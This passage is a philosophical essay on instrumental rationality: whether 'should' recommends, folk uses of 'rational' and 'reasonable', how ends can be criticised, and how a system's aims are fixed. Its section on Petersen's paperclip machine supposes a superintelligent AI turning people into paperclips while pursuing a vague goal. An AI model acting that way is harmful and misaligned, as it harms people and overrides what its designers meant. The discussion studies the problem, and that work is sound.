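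Two people who seem to disagree about what the investor should do may have different rows in mind. But if they agree about her aim and her options, and each is relying on his own information, they may really disagree about whether the shares will crash. We can settle that without asking whether making money on the stock market is good, so a socialist who would like to close the market could fill in the table as accurately as a banker.

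### Does "should" always recommend?

One objection is that saying a person should do something always involves recommending it. Hare thought that value words mainly serve to guide choices, and that someone who sincerely tells another person what he ought to do is prescribing it. On this view, using "should" without recommending anything is at best a secondary use of the word.

The objection is hard to reconcile with many ordinary remarks. "The burglar should have cut the alarm" comes too late to guide the burglar. Hare could answer that the remark still guides anyone in a similar position. But the speaker may not want to guide future burglars either, and the spectator who supports Botvinnik would be just as unhappy if Botvinnik's next opponent followed the spectator's advice.

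A better explanation of why "should" so often sounds like a recommendation is that people usually tell others what they should do because they want them to do it, so a hearer assumes this unless something shows otherwise. The speaker can cancel that suggestion without taking back the claim, just as someone who says that the corner shop sells milk suggests that it is open but can add that it is closed today. The spectator cancels the suggestion by adding that he hopes Fischer misses the move. At the dinner party, the friend already knows that the speaker eats meat, so the speaker does not need to add anything.

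Black's account of advice fits this explanation. He compared advising to promising, which a person has to do freely and knowingly. The recommendation then comes from the act of advising, and someone who merely thinks or whispers that Fischer should move his queen has not advised him.

The objection is stronger when the "should" is moral. G. E. Moore noted that it is strange to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it". It seems almost as strange to say "It is wrong to torture prisoners, but I have nothing against it". *Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* discusses Hare's test, on which an "ought" is moral only if the speaker necessarily adheres to it. This is a problem for Raz, who holds that "ought" has the same meaning in law and in morality. People can say what the law requires without endorsing it, so if they can't do the same with morality, "ought" would seem to have a different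 meaning in each. Raz replies that moral judgements can also be detached, but the paper argues that his examples fail.

An anthropologist can say that a widow ought to shave her head, meaning that the village's morality requires it. She could be said to be describing a morality rather than making a moral judgement. If so, Hare may be right about moral judgements and still be wrong about the spectator, whose remark was not a moral judgement.

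### The comparison with etiquette

Another objection grants that people can use "should" without endorsing anything, but doubts that this kind of "should" matters. Philosophers distinguish formal from authoritative normativity. Something is formally normative if it sets a standard that people can meet or fail to meet. It is authoritatively normative only if people really ought to meet that standard, or at least have a reason to. The rules of etiquette are formally normative, and so is a newly invented rule that everyone must hop on Thursdays. According to the objection, the claim that Fischer should move his queen is no more authoritative than the hopping rule.

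The spectator can accept this, because he was not trying to give Fischer a reason. McBride takes a similar view, and uses "normative" to cover any statement that sets up a notion of correctness. The objection is a problem only for someone who wants to use detached judgements to draw conclusions about what people really ought to do.

But the queen move differs from the hopping because Fischer cares about winning. He would be upset to learn that he had missed the move, while nobody would be upset to learn that they had failed to hop. Finlay thinks that an instrumental "ought" has authority over a person only to the extent that the person cares about the end in this way. Objectivists, who disagree with him about where reasons come from, will answer that the poisoner would be upset to learn that his dose was too small, but still had no reason to use a larger one.

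One could argue that detached statements get more authority from the requirement to be coherent. McBride suggests that they inherit whatever normativity the requirements of rationality have. He doesn't claim to show that we have reason to be rational. He quotes John Broome, who finds it plausible that rationality is normative but admits, "I simply cannot find an argument."

Some philosophers doubt that anything has the authority that etiquette lacks. They ask what an "ought simpliciter" could mean, that is, an ought that applies to us without being relative to any standard. In *The Ring of Gyges* (1997), David Copp argued that morality and self-interest are separate standards and that no further standpoint of reason ranks one above the other. If someone proposed such a standpoint, we could ask why its ranking should be authoritative. Finlay's end-relative theory also has no obvious room for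 an "ought simpliciter".

If these philosophers are right, the spectator's "should" has less authority than people might have hoped, but so does everyone else's. Anyone who thinks Cepheus could choose wrongly between his kingdom and his daughter will find this hard to believe.

### Helping with a plan

A person can judge a plan correctly and still do wrong by saying so. The spectator does not help Fischer by whispering a true sentence to his neighbour, but if he shouts the same sentence across the hall, he helps Fischer win and breaks the rules of the tournament.

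When the chemist tells the poisoner that he should use a larger dose, she may help him kill someone, but if she says the same thing about him in court, she may help convict him. Whether it is acceptable to tell someone this depends on who they are, whether they already know it, and what they are likely to do with it. She can truthfully say that she doesn't share the poisoner's aim, but this defends her judgement and not her decision to tell him. Kant thought that a physician's and a poisoner's instructions could serve their aims equally well, but it doesn't follow that giving them out is equally acceptable.

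It is often fine to help people with ends that one doesn't share. The man at the dinner party helps his friend follow a principle he thinks has no merit, because he respects his friend and the dish is easy to avoid. A bank may pay a former burglar to look for flaws in possible burglary plans so that it can improve its locks. He is useful to the bank only if he judges the plans by a burglar's standard.

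People can also help with a plan without judging it. A shopkeeper who sells a burglar wire cutters may not know why he wants them. And refusing to help does not require changing one's judgement. The chemist can refuse to answer when the poisoner asks about the dose. She might even be right to lie and say that the smaller dose is enough, but she would still know that it isn't.

### How people use "rational" and "reasonable"

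*Folk standards of sound judgment* (Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues, 2020) reports studies of whether people without philosophical training distinguish skill in pursuing one's own preferences from other kinds of good judgement. In one study, 239 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave the first three characteristics that came to mind for people who behave rationally, and for people who behave reasonably. They associated rational people more with logic and control of the emotions, and reasonable people more with honesty, kindness and fairness. In another study, 241 participants expected rational people to look for the best option, and reasonable people to be more willing to accept one that was good enough.

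The researchers found a similar difference in more than five billion words of online news. They took the 100 nouns that most often follow each adjective. Coders judged that 33 percent of the nouns after "rational" concerned individuals or abstract qualities, compared with 6 percent after "reasonable". Nouns that concern other people or changing circumstances, such as "precaution", made up 4 percent of those after "rational" and 40 percent of those after "reasonable".

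They also used economic games. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of $10 to give to an anonymous stranger, who has to accept the offer. Participants expected reasonable people to share 7 to 20 percent more than rational people. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Of 387 participants, 303 expected a reasonable person to cooperate, and only 190 expected a rational person to.

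Thinking about these words also slightly affected how people acted. In a study of 1,116 people, some recalled a time when they had acted reasonably and others a time when they had acted rationally, and then they all played the Dictator Game. The first group offered $4.28 on average, and the second offered $3.96.

When Grossmann and colleagues asked participants to choose representatives in games, negotiations and legal disputes, most favoured a rational agent for themselves and a reasonable one for the other party. This suggests they saw rationality as useful to the side that has it. If a player had cooperated in one round while the other player defected, participants thought defecting in the next round was both more rational and more reasonable than cooperating again, so they did not simply equate being reasonable with being nice.

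Most of the participants were North American, so the researchers repeated two of the studies in Pakistan with bank employees, street merchants and villagers who mostly barter. All three groups expected more generosity from reasonable people, although the difference was not statistically significant among the bank employees.

The results fit the idea that ordinary people recognize a kind of good judgement that doesn't depend on whether anyone else benefits. But the games do not separate being rational from being selfish. A player in the Dictator Game who most wants to help the stranger will best satisfy his own preferences by giving her all $10. Participants who expected a rational player to keep more of the money may have assumed that he wanted it, or they may have thought that being rational involves putting oneself first. An experiment to distinguish these explanations would have to tell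 participants what the player wants and vary it.

The setting may also matter. A later preprint, *The reasonable, the rational, and the good*, proposes that people connect rational judgement with rules, utility and well-defined problems. Fischer's problem is about as well defined as a problem can be, but most people's plans are not.

Grossmann and colleagues also did not test how people use "should", or whether calling a plan rational amounts to recommending it. They did not ask participants to judge a plan for an end the participants found repugnant. Researchers could describe a clever plan and a clumsy plan for the same robbery, and ask people which robber was more rational, which did what he should have done, and whether either had any reason to do what he did.

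## Criticising an end by the agent's other aims and beliefs

Someone who compares two robbers' plans takes the robbery as given. But a robber's other aims, and his beliefs about what the robbery will get him, may count against the robbery itself. An accomplice could point out that the safe is empty, or that the robber badly wants to see his daughter grow up and will miss it if he goes to prison. Neither remark relies on a standard that the robber rejects. The question is how many ends we can criticize in this way.

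### Faults by the agent's own standards

Many ends rest on a mistake. Hubin's example is wanting to wear a garlic necklace because one believes in vampires. This desire is derivative, meaning that the person has it because of another desire, in this case to be safe. Only derivative desires can be mistaken in this way, so someone who simply likes wearing garlic isn't making this mistake.

An end can also conflict with the person's other ends. A woman who wants to watch the late show every night may be too tired the next day for work that matters more to her. Hubin accepts that she may have reason to get rid of the desire, but thinks it still counts in favour of watching while she has it. The conflict shows only that she can't satisfy both ends. Which should take priority depends on how much she cares about each, and if she cared about them equally, the conflict would count no more against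 one than the other.

Some ends are hard to achieve by pursuing them. John Stuart Mill thought that people who aim only at their own happiness tend to miss it. Such a person has reason, by his own standards, to become interested in something else for its own sake, such as music. This shows that he should stop making happiness his constant aim, but not that he is wrong to want it.

Other ends are too vague to act on. A man who wants to be a good father can't tell from that aim alone whether to take a better-paid job in another city. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Henry Richardson argued that we can deliberate about such ends by making them more specific and checking how well the result fits our other commitments. The father may decide that he has to be home for dinner every night, then relax this requirement when he sees that it would mean giving up work he loves. He now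 takes being home for dinner to be part of being a good father, not just a means to it, so he has been reasoning about a final end.

A Humean could reply that the father was only finding out how to get what he had wanted all along. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts there is a sharp line between working out what one's final end is and finding means to a vaguer end. If he is right, the claim that we reason only about means rules out less than it seems to.

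People can also have ends they wish they didn't have. Harry Frankfurt's example is an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. He already agrees that he shouldn't pursue the drug. But his wish to be rid of the desire is itself a desire, and Gary Watson asked why it should have any special authority. A woman whose parents taught her that ambition is unbecoming may wish she did not want to run the company. Perhaps she should give up that wish and keep the ambition.

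### Dewey on the cost of the means

John Dewey thought we can't judge an end properly until we know what it takes to achieve it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he discusses Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork. People first taste it when a house with pigs inside burns down by accident, and from then on they burn down a house whenever they want more. Dewey points out that if an end's value didn't depend on the means, this wouldn't be absurd, since the people get the pork they wanted.

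Suppose a couple want a house by the sea, and then learn that they could pay for it only by working every weekend for twenty years. Dewey thought that an aim is a provisional plan for dealing with some problem, and that people should revise it as they learn more. The couple had imagined having the house without losing their weekends, which was not possible. It is therefore reasonable for them to come to want something else, perhaps a small boat, and not merely to conclude that the house is too expensive.

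A Humean can explain this without changing their view. The couple also want their weekends, and if they didn't, they wouldn't mind losing them. They may stop planning to buy the house but long for it as much as ever, in which case only their intention has changed. But Dewey is right that people who learn what an end involves often stop wanting it, and sometimes they come to enjoy the means for its own sake.

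What counts as a drawback still depends on what a person cares about. When the nephew learns that the poison is painful, he will treat his uncle's pain as a reason to reconsider only if it bothers him. Dewey hoped that inquiry would change what people care about as well as what they know. It may, but not necessarily for the better.

### What a better-informed person would want

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire irrational if it would not survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts as vividly as possible and at suitable times. By this test, a wish for children would be irrational if it disappeared when the person kept picturing dirty nappies and sleepless nights. Unlike the criticism about vampires, the test applies to final ends as well as derivative ones.

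Hubin objects that vivid information can remove a desire without showing that anything was wrong with it. A man who wants tripe for dinner might lose his appetite if he kept picturing where tripe comes from. But if he can eat it happily without thinking about this, it is hard to see why he shouldn't. Your wish to spend your life with someone might likewise not survive your learning every thought that person has ever had, but you will never learn them all. Picturing the facts could even cause a chemical change in the brain that destroyed a person's capacity to desire anything.

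Hubin concludes that what matters is whether a desire should survive learning the facts, not whether it would. The investor's desire for shares in Megamotors should not survive, because she wanted them only to make money and they were about to crash. We can say this without mentioning psychotherapy. When the desire is for a final end, though, we need another standard for judging whether it should survive, and Brandt's test was supposed to supply one.

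Peter Railton's version avoids some of these problems. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he explains what is good for a person by asking what a fully informed version of him would want his actual self to want. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead. Railton's test also works better in the tripe case. The informed diner may have lost his own taste for tripe, but he can still want his ignorant self to enjoy his dinner.

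Michael Smith applied a similar idea to reasons for action. On his view, a person has reason to do whatever her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances. He uses Watson's example of a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, feels like hitting his opponent with his racket. If the player were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But if he walks over in his present state, he may well hit his opponent, so his fully rational self would want him to leave the court.

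For Smith, being fully rational includes having unified and coherent desires. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that if we have normative reasons at all, everyone who became fully rational would want the same things done in the same circumstances. We could then criticize the nephew after all, but Street's coherent eccentrics are a reason to doubt that people would converge.

Connie Rosati and others have objected that a fully informed self may be too different from the actual person to speak for her. For example, a woman might be content with a quiet life in a village, while her informed counterpart knows vividly what it is like to be a general, an opera singer and a heroin addict. With that knowledge, the counterpart might find the village unbearably dull, or might no longer care much about anything, so it is not clear why the villager should defer to her. Sobel has also argued that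 nobody could know all these lives in the required way, because some can be experienced only by a person who has never known anything else.

Defenders can give the informed self less information, or stipulate that she keeps the villager's temperament. But the more of the villager's present attitudes she keeps, the fewer of the villager's ends she is likely to criticize. We could also ask the villager whether she would trust someone who had changed in this way. That relies on the attitudes we wanted to test, though it seems fair to her. This difficulty doesn't arise for Lonnie, because the adviser he needs differs from him only in knowing about dehydration.

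### Maurice's holidays

Smith's appeal to coherent desires suggests that we can criticize people for combinations of preferences even if no single preference is irrational. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome calls Humeans who accept this "moderate". They accept, for example, that preferences should be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. Extreme Humeans don't accept even this requirement. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable.

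His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, home to Rome, and mountaineering to home. Whichever of the three he has, he would rather have one of the others. If he had a ticket to Rome, he might pay a little to cancel it and stay at home, a little more to go mountaineering instead, and a little more to switch back to Rome. He would then have a ticket to Rome again, but less money.

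Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains how Maurice could defend himself. If he stays at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he will look like a coward, but not if he stays at home when he could have gone to Rome. He can therefore say that these are two different outcomes, and that he ranks his options like this, from best to worst:

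1. staying at home after turning down Rome
2. going to Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home after turning down mountaineering

All three of his original preferences fit this ranking, and the cycle has vanished.

Sometimes a finer description is clearly right. Mamou cites Amartya Sen's example of a guest whose host lets him choose one of two pieces of fruit and keeps the other for herself. He prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but when offered the two apples, he politely takes the small one. It would be silly to call him irrational, because taking the big apple and leaving his host a small one is different from taking it and leaving her an orange.

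The trouble is that the same defence works for everybody. Suppose we describe each of Maurice's options by what he turns down to get it:

| Choice | Outcome he prefers | Outcome he likes less |
|---|---|---|
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome, having refused mountaineering | Mountaineering, having refused Rome |
| Home or Rome | Home, having refused Rome | Rome, having refused home |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering, having refused home | Home, having refused mountaineering |

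There are now six outcomes, and each appears in only one row. Transitivity applies only when preferences share an outcome, as "A over B" and "B over C" share B. These three preferences share none, so they can't violate transitivity whichever way each one goes, even if the person chose his holidays by tossing a coin.

Decision theory usually also requires what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls completeness. For any two options, a person must prefer one or be indifferent between them. Maurice would then have to compare staying at home after refusing Rome with staying at home after refusing mountaineering, although nobody could offer him that choice. But the requirement doesn't restrict the choices he can actually face, because he can rank such pairs in whatever way makes his preferences consistent.

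Broome thinks we have to limit these redescriptions, and suggests two ways to do it. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let Maurice distinguish them but require him to be indifferent between them if there is no such difference. Suppose that looking like a coward in one case of staying at home does not make it rational to prefer the other. Then, on the first proposal, staying at home is a single outcome, and Maurice's preferences are cyclic again. On the second, he must rank both ways of staying at home equally, which he fails to do because he puts one above Rome and the other below mountaineering.

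Either proposal restores some force to transitivity. But each implies that a preference between the two ways of staying at home would be irrational whatever else Maurice preferred, and no Humean can accept that. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean has to become an extreme one or stop being a Humean. He leaves open whether Maurice is irrational, since that depends on whether it is rational to care about looking like a coward. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* also criticizes using finer descriptions to protect decision theory from counterexamples.

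James Dreier, who finds Humeanism attractive, replies to Broome in *Rational preference* that we should ask Maurice whether he cares about the relation between what he chooses and what he turns down. If Maurice hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care, he is irrational. If he does care, he should prefer staying at home, having turned down Rome, to going mountaineering, even though he can never choose between them.

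Mamou objects that this test can fail people who are as reasonable as Maurice. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but for a different reason. Being in Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. She fails Dreier's test because she prefers mountaineering to staying at home whatever else she has turned down. In her case, we need to describe the trip to Rome more finely. Dreier could extend the test to every option, but Mamou thinks it asks too much of people to compare all these impossible pairs before we call them rational.

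Mamou thinks that decision theory assumes a description that includes everything relevant to the agent, and can't be used to judge whether a description is legitimate. This suggests a better reply for the moderate Humean: distinguish outcomes only where the agent cares about the difference. Maurice is then consistent if he minds looking like a coward, but inconsistent by his own standards if he doesn't mind and the cycle is just an oversight.

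This reply works only if we have evidence, other than people's choices, of what they care about. Otherwise the cycle itself would show that Maurice cared, and nobody could ever be inconsistent. We often have such evidence, since people explain themselves and get embarrassed. The reply also means that we can't criticize a man who truly cares whether the holiday he turned down had a blue brochure. Broome would probably consider this a serious defect, but Humeans already accept that people can rationally care about very odd things.

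### Ends that pass every test

Hubin sets aside desires that are impossible to satisfy, like the mathematician's wish to prove a conjecture that has no proof, because they don't trouble Hume's critics. The critics are troubled by a person who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. That preference could be satisfied, since the world might well be destroyed, just as the nephew's uncle can certainly die.

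A basic desire is one that does not depend on any other desire. Hubin thinks that if such a desire can be satisfied, it is never irrational in a way that stops it from giving the person a reason. Richard Norman had argued, using an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, that wanting a saucer of mud makes no sense unless the person can say what is desirable about having one. Hubin answers that we may be unable to understand such a person, but we can still understand why someone who wants to hold a saucer of mud should pick one up. We can't give a further reason for wanting to avoid pain either. That desire is easier to explain, because nearly everyone has it, but the explanation doesn't justify it.

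An objectivist will say that pain is bad and that this is our reason for wanting to avoid it. Hubin replies that we can always invent some standard by which a person's desires are mistaken, and that critics must show why reason requires us to accept their standard. He admits that he has answered only particular arguments and has not proved that basic desires can never be irrational in this way.

Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, finds this sort of view hard to believe. Her examples include John Rawls's man who wants only to count blades of grass, someone who spends his evenings howling at the moon, and the billionaire Howard Hughes, who spent his last years drugged in a dark, sealed room, watching old films while he accumulated land and money. She considers these ends plainly irrational, but a theory on which rationality is just the efficient satisfaction of desires can't explain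 why. Some scholars have argued that Hume had a standard for final ends based on the calm passions. Piper argues that the texts don't support this, and that he meant what he said about the scratched finger. In her later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she adds that on the Humean model such ends are at most signs of illness, which has no connection with irrationality.

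Her examples are persuasive partly because we suspect that these people are unhappy or would like to change. If so, we can criticize their ends by their own standards. It is less obvious that a man who counts grass contentedly, and would continue however much he learned, is irrational rather than very strange. The nephew is a more troubling case. If he isn't mistaken about his uncle, cares more about the killing than about his freedom, and is glad to be the kind of person who wants it, then we can't criticize his end by his own standards.

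### Petersen's paperclip machine

Petersen is more hopeful about artificial agents. He argues that having to make a complicated goal coherent might lead a very intelligent machine to behave ethically, even if its goal was to make as many paperclips as possible.

The goal of making paperclips is vaguer than it looks. It leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into clips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to learn much of its goal. But it is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. Learning requires a standard of correctness, and meeting that standard would then seem to be the machine's real final goal. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma".

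He thinks coherence solves the problem, because it can favour one version of a goal over another without being a further goal. For example, the machine has to reject a version that both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres long. Its beliefs matter too, since it can't coherently plan to make clips out of a material it believes does not exist.

Coherence alone does not make an agent ethical. Petersen acknowledges Allan Gibbard's point that a perfectly coherent Caligula might seek to maximize suffering, so he adds that a coherent agent needs its later selves to cooperate with its plans. If the agent is a program that can copy itself, there may be no sharp line between a later self and a descendant that shares its goals. Both belong to what Bostrom calls a "teleological thread", a series of agents with the same goal.

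Petersen then extends the thread backwards. The machine's designers gave it a goal, just as it gives goals to its successors, so it should consult their intentions to find out what its own goal is. They presumably wanted paperclips that people could use. The designer might instead have been a mad scientist who wanted to turn everything and everyone into paperclips as revenge on her first boss, at an office supply store. Even then, the machine will see that she belongs to longer threads herself, and that no sharp line separates her goals from other people's. It will end up looking for the most coherent way to combine everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

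The backward step seems the weakest. Petersen says he added it himself, while he takes the earlier steps from claims that Bostrom accepts. A machine has an obvious reason to care about its successors' goals, because what they do will affect whether its current goals are achieved, but that reason doesn't extend to its predecessors' intentions. Suppose a woman inherits a bakery and learns that her grandfather opened it only to ruin a rival. She can coherently ignore his purpose and keep baking because she loves bread.

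Petersen could answer that she already knows what she wants, whereas the machine's goal is still vague. If the machine is trying to find out what its designers meant, their intentions are relevant. But then it already has the goal of doing what they meant, which engineers would have to give it. Without that goal, the machine could make its vague goal precise in any consistent way, for instance by deciding that the smallest possible clips count because it can make more of them.

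The step from the designers to everyone else is also doubtful. There may be no sharp line between one person's goals and another's, but it doesn't follow that the machine must treat them all alike. A basketball coach can choose a tall player over a short one even though there is no sharp line between tall and short.

Petersen notes that the argument doesn't apply to machines with simple goals. If engineers could specify the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip, the machine might have nothing left to learn, and people would "still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that very intelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. His summary of the argument contains six claims. If they were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 0.82 to give a 0.3 probability that all six are true. If the backward step had a probability of 0.5 and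 the other five stayed at 0.82, the combined probability would fall to about 0.19.

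## What settles the aims of a goal-directed system

Petersen's paperclip machine has to work out what its goal is, so there must be a fact about the goal that it can get right or wrong. There must also be such a fact whenever we say that a system has failed by its own aims. If a system's aim were whatever its behaviour achieved, the system could never fail, a point Korsgaard makes about people. Something other than behaviour has to fix the aim, and there are several views about what that is.

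### Four answers about a thermostat

Suppose a family sets its thermostat to 20 degrees, but a lamp next to it keeps the air around the sensor three degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The heating then switches off when the room reaches 17. The family is cold, but whether the thermostat has failed by its own aim depends on what that aim is.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow explained purpose by feedback. On their account, a machine such as a homing torpedo has a goal because the gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next. For the thermostat, this is the gap between the setting on the dial and the temperature at the sensor, and an error is any gap that remains. With the lamp on, there is no gap, so the thermostat hasn't failed. It would fail if someone opened a window in January and the heating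 couldn't keep up. Israel Scheffler later objected that a cat may crouch at a mousehole with no mouse in it. The cat is plainly after a mouse, but there is no distance to one for feedback to reduce.

Larry Wright's *Functions* (1973) instead explains a thing's function by why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is their function. Ruth Millikan developed a related view, that a thing's function depends on what its ancestors did that got them copied. A thing can therefore have a function it never performs. The function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, for example, though most never do. Manufacturers keep making thermostats because earlier ones kept rooms near the temperature on the dial, so that is a thermostat's function, and the thermostat by the lamp is not performing it. It may not be broken, though, since the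 earlier ones succeeded without lamps beside them.

The history of copying matters because Wright's simpler account has odd results. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a gas hose but passes out from the fumes before he can fix it. The leak is still there because it released gas, but releasing gas is hardly its function. Millikan's account also has an odd result, which is that an exact duplicate of the thermostat that came together by accident would have no function and so could not malfunction.

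The designer's purpose usually matches the system's function, because manufacturers copy designs that do what their designers meant. But a prototype has a designer before it has any history of success, and most biologists would say that the heart acquired its history without one. Owners have purposes too. If the family had installed the thermostat only to stop the pipes freezing while they were away, a room at 17 degrees would serve their purpose.

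Daniel Dennett held that we can credit a system, even a thermostat, with beliefs and desires if doing so helps us predict it. On this view, an error is a departure from what the system would do if it were rational and its beliefs were true. We could say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and wrongly believes that it is. Or we could say that it wants the air by the sensor to be at 20, and has what it wants. Only the first interpretation includes an error, but both predict the same clicks. Dennett thought that fewer interpretations fit a system as it becomes more complicated. If the thermostat also had a camera and an arm, and used them to move the lamp, we would have good reason to say that it cared about the room.

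### Three explanations of one poisoning

Adding complexity does not completely remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a computer could learn what a person wants by observing only his behaviour. They divide the person into a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those numbers into behaviour. The planner includes all his skill and biases.

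Suppose the nephew can either pour the poison into his uncle's tea or throw it away, and he pours it. At least three combinations of planner and reward fit what he did:

| Kind of nephew | How he chooses | Value of pouring | Value of throwing it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | Takes the action he values most | 1 | 0 |
| Perverse | Takes the action he values least | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | Pours, whatever the values are | 0 | 0 |

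The competent nephew has done as well as he could by his own aims. The perverse nephew has made the worst choice available to him, because he would rather have thrown the poison away. The indifferent nephew can neither succeed nor fail.

Watching him for longer doesn't help. Suppose, as Armstrong and Mindermann do, that the computer is given what he would do in every possible situation. It can still assign 1 to whatever he would do in each situation and 0 to everything else, and conclude that he is always competent. It can also reverse the signs and conclude that he is always perverse, or set every value to 0. Any reward function fits his behaviour if we choose a suitable planner.

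A scientist faced with several theories that fit the data would usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Suppose the shortest program for the nephew's complete behaviour is a million characters long. Any planner and reward that fit him reproduce that behaviour when we apply the planner to the reward, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than a million characters. But we can build each pair in the table by adding a few lines to the program for his behaviour, which makes all three about as simple as possible.

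A realistic account of the nephew would also have to distinguish his wants from his biases and say how strong each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue but do not prove that this takes a lot of extra information. Even if it didn't, simplicity could not distinguish the realistic account from its exact opposite, in which he wants the reverse of everything and always plans backwards, because the opposite account adds only a couple of minus signs.

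The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true account has the shortest possible name. Counting a program's running time doesn't help much. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude the pairs in the table, but one could get around this by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the competent pair in others.

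Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem of deriving "ought" from "is", with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison is rather loose, because what the nephew wants is a fact about him, and we could know it without knowing what he ought to do. But we have to assume something about what he wants or how well he plans before we can call anything he does a mistake by his own standards.

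### Assumptions that break the tie

One assumption comes from the meaning of "want". Many philosophers think that a desire is, roughly, a state that tends to bring about the thing desired. On this view, a "desire" to throw the poison away that always led the nephew to pour it would not be a desire at all. But we can't tell from this assumption which of a normal person's actions are mistakes.

Computer scientists often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. Under this assumption, the options a person chooses most often over many choices are the ones he values most. This works badly when mistakes are systematic. For example, it implies that a man who smokes every day values smoking, even if he says he wishes he didn't smoke.

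In practice, people do work out each other's aims, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share what they call normative assumptions, which we could not have learned from observation alone. For example, if the nephew looks at the label on the bottle, screams and calls an ambulance, we conclude that he didn't mean to poison anyone. That conclusion assumes that people scream when things go against their wishes, but the perverse nephew might scream for joy.

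We can also try to infer someone's aims from how they reach a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a full house and Bob can beat her only with four tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money, estimate her chance of winning from the cards, and call when it is above a half. Or she may be in love with Bob and want him to win, judge from his confidence that she will probably lose, and call when her chance is below a half. Inspecting her reasoning can tell us which is true only if we know which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob, and those parts are not labelled.

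The four answers about the thermostat can also serve as assumptions of this kind. If we know that a manufacturer built a device to heat rooms, we won't take seriously the idea that it aims to avoid warm rooms but is very bad at it.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure how strongly a system's behaviour points to a goal. It starts from Dennett's idea that we should attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be to the left or the right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The paper compares two ways of predicting the mouse's move, one that assumes the mouse is trying, imperfectly, to get the cheese, and one that relies on a coin toss.

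A prediction's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The best prediction from the cheese hypothesis gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese, so its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The coin-flip prediction gives each direction a probability of 0.5, so it scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. This would be 0.69 for a mouse that always went to the cheese and 0 for one that moved at random.

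A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because knowing where the cheese was would let us predict the mouse's movements just as well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest counting the score as negative when a system does worse than chance. This seems sensible, but it assumes that mice don't aim to avoid cheese.

The measure also doesn't distinguish final ends from some means. Suppose the nephew's actions can affect his inheritance only through his uncle's death. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases, a person is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate event as towards the result. So the nephew would score at least as highly for wanting his uncle dead as for wanting the money, even if he cared only about the money.

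It is also hard to tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal when the goal is easy to reach. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area of a grid that a simulated agent had to reach. The agent always acted optimally, but its score for that goal fell as the area grew, because when many routes lead to the goal, reaching it is weak evidence that the agent was trying to. But an agent that never acts randomly can get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. A researcher therefore has to decide in advance which goals to consider. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this is unavoidable, since we can describe every system that produces outputs as if it had a goal.

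Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score shows only how well a certain model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We could test this by offering the mouse bread or feeding it beforehand, and each result would rule out some of these goals. We would never rule out every alternative, but that is true of most scientific hypotheses.

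Looking inside a system isn't always easier. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because very different weights can produce the same behaviour, but they grant that the program's limitations might explain the failure. The experiment doesn't show that researchers would fail if they used other methods or studied the activity inside a large model.

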